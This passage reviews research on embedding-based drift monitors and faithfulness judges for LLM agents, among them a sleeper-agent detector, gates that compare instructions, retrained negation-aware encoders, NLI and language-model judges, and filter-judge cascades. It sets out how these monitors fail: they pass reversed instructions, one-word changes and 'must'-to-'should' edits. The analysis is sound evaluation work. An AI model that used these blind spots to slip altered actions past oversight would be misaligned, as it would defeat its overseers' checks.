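Several proposals use embeddings to monitor agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) defines drift in an agent's memory as the distance between the embedding of its current notes and that of an accurate record, and calls this a tractable proxy for corruption of the memory's meaning. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) averages the embeddings of known safe responses and flags a new response that is unusually far from the average. It measures distance in standard deviations of the safe responses, so it doesn't reuse a raw cosine threshold from another model. The method would still have trouble with a harmful response that differs from a safe one by a word.

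*SAHOO* (2026) describes safeguards for AI systems that improve themselves, including a drift index that combines semantic, lexical, structural and distributional signals. The semantic signal is the cosine distance, halved to run from 0 to 1. The lexical signal measures how much word frequencies have changed. If an edit reversed a text's meaning but left a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, the semantic drift would be only 0.02. The lexical signal would probably also miss the reversal if the edit swapped one word in a long text, because the word frequencies would barely change.

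*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures into an index of an agent's stability, from 0 to 1. One measure, with a weight of 0.10, is the cosine similarity between the agent's outputs for equivalent inputs. An alarm is triggered only if the index falls below 0.75, so even a cosine of 0 could not trigger it if the other measures stayed at 1. Those measures include changes in which tools the agent uses and how often people have to intervene, which could reveal a reversal in the agent's outputs that the cosine misses.

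Frias cites Rath's suggestion that embedding measures are less sensitive to shifts in meaning than human judgment. Rath offered it to explain why one group of measures fell by 45 percent while another fell by 46. The data came from simulated workflows, and no people rated the outputs. Rath's paper therefore gives no independent support for the audit.

*DriftGuard* (2026) measures drift by comparing an agent's actions rather than embeddings. A language model extracts the agent's next action and records the tool, its arguments and the structure of the plan in a fixed format. A program then checks whether these match the original action. If the agent's next step changed from withholding a drug to administering it, the two records would differ however similar the surrounding text was. The method works only if the language model extracts the action correctly and the text leads to a definite action.

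## Attempts to repair or replace the embedding judge

A developer whose similarity gate accepts reversed instructions can retrain the embedding model, change how the gate uses the similarity score, or switch to a model that takes both texts as one input. Researchers have tried all three, and most of the improvements made something else worse.

### Retraining on altered facts

Adeola retrained a small embedding model to respond to facts rather than wording. The data, called FOF-Bench, consists of 83,263 sets of three texts: an original passage, a rewrite that keeps its facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed. The originals came from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, short stories and logic exercises, and a language model wrote the other two versions. In one set, the near-copy changes a "magnesium surface" to a "beryllium surface", while the rewrite keeps the magnesium but is more than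 twice as long as the original.

Adeola used contrastive training, with the rewrite as the match and the near-copy as a hard negative. Hoche and colleagues used the same idea when they trained their operator on wrong answers to the same question. The table shows the results on 8,327 held-out sets.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine, original and faithful rewrite | 0.8269 | 0.9823 |
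| Mean cosine, original and altered copy | 0.9919 | 0.9495 |
| Sets with the rewrite closer than the altered copy | 0.42% | 29.37% |
| AUROC | 0.007 | 0.400 |

After training, the rewrites had a higher average cosine than the altered copies, but the altered copy was still closer in about 71 percent of sets. This can happen if the model succeeds by a wide margin on some sets and fails narrowly on the rest. If the failures had an average margin of −0.01, for example, the successes would have to average about +0.14. A judge has to decide each case separately, so the model's 29 percent success rate is a better measure of its usefulness than the averages are.

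Like Frias's naive comparison, FOF-Bench ties word overlap to the label, so the starting figure of 0.42 percent understates how much the untrained model responds to facts. The improvement is also hard to interpret, because the test has no near-copies that leave the facts unchanged, such as one that replaces "begin" with "start". Some of the drop in the altered copies' cosines could come from the trained model reacting more strongly to any changed word, whether or not it affects the facts.

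Adeola also lists length and style as possible confounders, since the rewrites are much longer. Length probably explains little of the gain, because the model did worse on sets with longer rewrites before training, and the amount of expansion made almost no difference after training. Nobody checked the generated texts for mistakes, so some "faithful" rewrites may contain errors.

Retraining made the model worse at recognising partial agreement. The rewrites in its training data kept every fact, so it learned to treat a missing fact as a difference. A simple classifier used the embeddings to label a standard set of NLI pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and its accuracy fell from 71 to 53 percent. On news summaries, the correlation between a summary's cosine similarity to its article and experts' ratings of its factual consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02.

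Experts rated a summary of a football story about a possible Chelsea signing as fully consistent with its article, but its cosine fell from 0.91 to 0.45, apparently because it left out details. Another football summary combined the correct Liverpool names with false claims, and its cosine rose from 0.41 to 0.89. Most sound answers leave out most of their source, so this model would be a poor judge of faithfulness. It is better suited to checking a full rewrite, where omissions matter.

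### Encoders trained on negation

Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) made an earlier attempt to improve how embedding models handle negation. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, they compiled CANNOT, a set of 68,780 sentence pairs, half negations and half paraphrases. They retrained a popular encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, on most of these pairs and some human-rated machine translations. They then measured how strongly the new model, NegMPNet, reacted to different translation errors. On the scale below, an unrelated sentence scores about 1.

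| Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Replaced name | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Replaced number | 0.01 | 0.02 |

NegMPNet became much better at detecting negation but worse at detecting wrong names, and its sensitivity to wrong numbers barely changed. A developer who tested only negation would have missed the decline on names. Its average score on standard search tasks also fell from 43.1 to 36.1, although it improved on text classification.

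*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* describes a later model, HedgeMPNet, which starts from the same encoder but uses more varied training data. GPT-3.5 wrote four kinds of negation for each of about 31,000 sentences, including some without the word "not", such as changing "is flying" to "is grounded". It also wrote two hedged versions of each sentence, which served as matches.

The variety seems to have helped. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85, so the new model was not simply lowering the cosine whenever the word "no" appeared.

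NevIR is a search test with pairs of queries that differ in a negation. A model has to rank two documents correctly for both queries, which guessing achieves 25 percent of the time. The original encoder scored 8.1 percent, NegMPNet 18.1 percent and HedgeMPNet 40.6 percent. Scores can fall below guessing because a model that ignores the negation ranks the same document first for both queries and fails.

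HedgeMPNet's score on standard search tasks fell from 43.1 to 35.8, about the same loss as NegMPNet's. A developer can avoid this loss by keeping the old model for search and using the new one only as a judge. But the new model can't use the old model's stored document vectors, so the system has to embed every source a second time.

### Reweighting the vectors

Cao's reweighting method leaves the embedding model alone and changes only how much each entry of its vectors counts. A cosine is a sum of contributions, one from each entry. For every training example, Cao subtracts an entry's contribution to the cosine with a negation from its contribution to the cosine with a paraphrase. Averaging over the examples and dividing by the largest average gives a value v for each entry, and the entry's weight is

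w = exp(a v) / Σ exp(a v′)

where the sum runs over all entries and a controls how strongly the weights differ. Entries that help to separate paraphrases from negations get more weight.

Suppose the topic entries contribute 0.86 to a sentence's cosine with a paraphrase and 0.96 to its cosine with a negation, while the polarity entries contribute +0.04 and −0.04. The paraphrase scores 0.90 and the negation 0.92. Suppose also that the polarity entries account for 4 percent of every vector's squared length. If reweighting makes the polarity contributions five times as large, every squared length grows by a factor of 1.16, and the cosines become 1.06/1.16 = 0.91 for the paraphrase and 0.76/1.16 = 0.66 for the negation.

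The method needs little data. With 200 training examples from SemAntoNeg, the test that combines negations with antonyms, the average accuracy of eight models rose from 59 to 74 percent, and using 1,000 examples raised it only about one point more. Weights that Cao learned from simple negations instead did not transfer well, raising average accuracy on SemAntoNeg by only 2.4 points, and by less than 0.1 for two of the models.

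The weights learned from simple negations lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by only about one point. Cao recommends using the weighted vectors only for tasks that depend on negation and the original vectors for everything else. The kind of error in an answer usually isn't known in advance, so a judge would need to compute scores from both sets of vectors and combine them by some rule.

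### Adjusting the gate

Frias tested two simpler repairs that leave the embeddings as they are. One replaced the audited drift guard's encoder with mxbai, one of the two strongest encoders in the matched-overlap experiment. The other added word overlap to the decision so that the gate could allow for the effect of wording on the cosine. Frias fitted both on the texts of the two-by-two experiment and recorded the pass marks and predictions before running the tests.

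The table gives the balanced accuracy of each repair on the two sets of instructions from the drift-guard audit.

| Repair | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Better encoder | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine combined with word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |

Frias had predicted that the better encoder would fail and that the combined gate would pass, with at least 0.70 on the second set. The combined gate probably failed because the faithful rewrites differed between the sets. In the first set, they shared between 11 and 50 percent of their words with the originals, while the altered instructions shared about 65 percent on average. In the second set, the faithful rewrites shared from 6 to 79 percent, so overlap was no longer a useful clue.

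The first result was fragile anyway, because that set has only five faithful rewrites alongside its 26 altered instructions. A balanced accuracy of 0.750 means that the gate caught 13 of the 26 altered instructions and approved all five rewrites. Rejecting one rewrite would have lowered the score to 0.65. Neither number is precise, but the gate missed half the altered instructions even on its better test, so it is a weak repair.

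### NLI models and rerankers

Sinha replaced the embedding model with cross-encoders on HaluEval, where the embedding score had flagged every correct answer at the 95 percent coverage target. A reranker, a cross-encoder trained to order search results, flagged 99 percent of correct answers. Two NLI models combined flagged 57 percent at a coverage of 93 percent. The single NLI model in Sinha's own detector had flagged every correct answer, so the choice of model and the way of combining scores made a large difference.

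Frias also tested an NLI model in place of the cosine. Its AUROC was 0.831 on the first set of instructions and 0.533 (confidence interval 0.36 to 0.71) on the second. The combined gate showed the same pattern, so one set of texts isn't enough to judge any repair.

NLI models may miss some of Frias's changes because the original text entails the changed version. For example, "staff must record the dose" arguably entails "staff should record the dose", so a check that runs only from the original to the rewrite would accept the weaker instruction. Checking entailment in the other direction as well should catch it.

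### Language models as judges

Large language models generally do better than embedding models when they process both texts together. On NevIR, Llama-3-8B scored 74 percent without special training, and HedgeMPNet scored 41 percent. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports that further training on negated and hedged sentences raised Llama's score to 78 percent but lowered its accuracy on school math problems from 75 to 67 percent. The trade-off seen in embedding models therefore also affects larger models.

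Sinha's language-model judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly flagged 7 percent of HaluEval's sound answers, far fewer than the embedding-based detector, but it missed a third of the false ones. Sinha concludes that the task "is solvable through reasoning". However, the prompt allowed only a one-word verdict, so the model could not write out any reasoning before it answered. It also received the document and the answer without the question. This may be one reason it missed false answers, because a bare answer such as "Labour Party" can look faithful to a document that mentions the party.

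*C2-Faith* (2026) reports higher coverage on a different task. The experiment replaced one step in a chain of reasoning with a step that did not follow from the others. GPT-4.1 detected 83 percent of the replacements and wrongly flagged 11 percent of the original steps.

Newer judges agree fairly well with people. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine language models turn short lists of facts into sentences in four languages. They rated samples of the output for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 and compared their ratings with those of several judges. The table gives the results for 108 outputs that they had not used to refine the judges' instructions. Weighted kappa measures agreement, correcting for chance and counting large disagreements more heavily. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

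| Judge | Same rating as people | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4% | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 69.4% | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 71.3% | 0.711 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 48.1% | 0.350 |

The 108 examples are too few to rank the top three, but DeepSeek was clearly worse. Kochelka and colleagues had refined the instructions using DeepSeek, and its kappa on those examples was 0.555. As with Frias's repairs, the result on familiar texts overstated performance on new ones.

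Language-model judges are also more prone than embedding models to let their own knowledge influence their ratings when they should only compare a sentence with the input. Kimi K3's ratings were 0.35 points higher than people's when the input facts were true, but only 0.16 points higher when the researchers had made those facts false.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found a stronger form of this bias by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. Judges often rejected an answer that matched the new reference, and their accuracy fell more when the replacement was random than when it was plausible. In the earlier example of a leaflet that misprints a museum's opening year as 1921, such a judge might reject "1921" as unfaithful because it was trained on the right year. An embedding model would give two identical answers a cosine similarity of 1, whether or not they were true.

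Small changes in meaning also remain a problem for language-model judges. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven of these judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then edited the claims and checked whether the verdicts changed. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5 percent of harmless edits, but changed it on only 31.9 percent of the edits that human annotators said should change it.

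All seven judges were better at noticing when an edit made a claim broader, such as by changing "this basin" to "all basins", than when it made the claim more confident, such as by removing "may". The gap was about 12 percentage points. Frias's drift guard also did worst on changes in how strongly something was worded, when "must" became "should". Replacing the guard with a language model might therefore not fully fix its most serious weakness.

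Chen and colleagues compared separate verdicts on the two versions of a claim, which is a harder test than comparing the versions directly. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested a direct comparison, using restaurant reviews that people had edited to change the opinion of the food or service. In 89 of 529 pairs, most of the human annotators found that the edit had not changed the opinion. Two language-model judges rejected 84 percent of these failed edits, and 94 percent of the pairs they accepted were correct. A change of opinion in a review is probably easier to notice than a missing "may".

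A language-model judge is not always better than a simpler method. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from four models with up to 3 billion parameters. The judge gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than false ones, and so did an entropy-based method. Asking the answering model to evaluate itself worked best, with an AUROC of 0.688.

Errors by language-model judges can also affect the tests used to compare detectors. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using GPT-4o-mini to decide which answers count as hallucinations. GPT-4o-mini has the reference answers, so its task is easier than in Sinha's test, but a detector that shares GPT-4o-mini's mistakes would still look more accurate than it is.

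### Filtering before judging

Sinha suggests reducing the cost of a language-model judge by putting an embedding filter in front of it, so that the judge checks only the answers that the filter flags. An answer then counts as a hallucination only if both stages flag it. If the two stages make their mistakes independently, the combined rates are

coverage = c₁ × c₂ and false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

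where c₁ and f₁ belong to the filter and c₂ and f₂ to the judge. A factual error that the filter passes never reaches the judge, so even a perfect judge could not raise the combined coverage above c₁.

The next table applies this to 1,000 answers, 100 of them hallucinations. It uses Sinha's HaluEval results for GPT-4o-mini and for the detector that averages embedding, NLI and word-matching scores.

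| Filter's coverage and false positive rate | Answers sent to the judge | Hallucinations caught | Sound answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 67 | 63 |
| 94.3% and 100% | 994 | 63 | 63 |
| 80.6% and 90.2% | 892 | 54 | 57 |
| 67% and about 78% | 769 | 45 | 49 |

With the last setting, the filter saves 231 calls to the judge but misses 22 of the 67 hallucinations that the judge would have caught. Skipping 231 answers at random would miss only about 15. The filter does worse than chance because, at these settings, it flags a larger share of sound answers than of hallucinations.

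The exact numbers depend on the independence assumption. The loss is smaller if most of the hallucinations that the filter passes are ones the judge would have missed anyway. With the filter at 80.6 percent coverage, the number caught could range from 48 to 67. Frias's drift guard is a more extreme case. It approved all 56 altered instructions, so a judge placed behind it would have received none of them.

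The same design works well when the errors are easy for embeddings to detect. The filter flagged 94.3 percent of the answers that Sinha swapped between documents, and it flagged no sound answers. If the judge were as accurate on these answers as on HaluEval, the system would catch 63 hallucinations with 94 calls instead of 1,000.

A developer can also reverse the roles, so that the filter rejects answers that are clearly off topic and the judge checks the rest. Suppose a strict filter catches 30 percent of hallucinations and wrongly rejects 1 percent of sound answers. The judge then checks 961 answers, and together the two catch 77 hallucinations and wrongly flag 71 sound answers. This raises the share of hallucinations caught from 67 percent with the judge alone to 77 percent, but it saves only 39 calls to the judge.

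Cherif's routing method chooses a cheaper or more expensive detector for each input based on the input's characteristics. Cherif reports that this cut costs by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of quality, although the detectors' quality on those small models' answers was already modest.

How much these savings matter depends on the judge's price. Sinha puts the cost of GPT-4o-mini at about 10 cents per 1,000 answers, so skipping 231 calls would save roughly two cents. Stronger judges cost more. Kochelka and colleagues had about 100,000 outputs to rate and used Kimi K3 because they found Claude Opus 5 too expensive, though its ratings had the highest weighted kappa.
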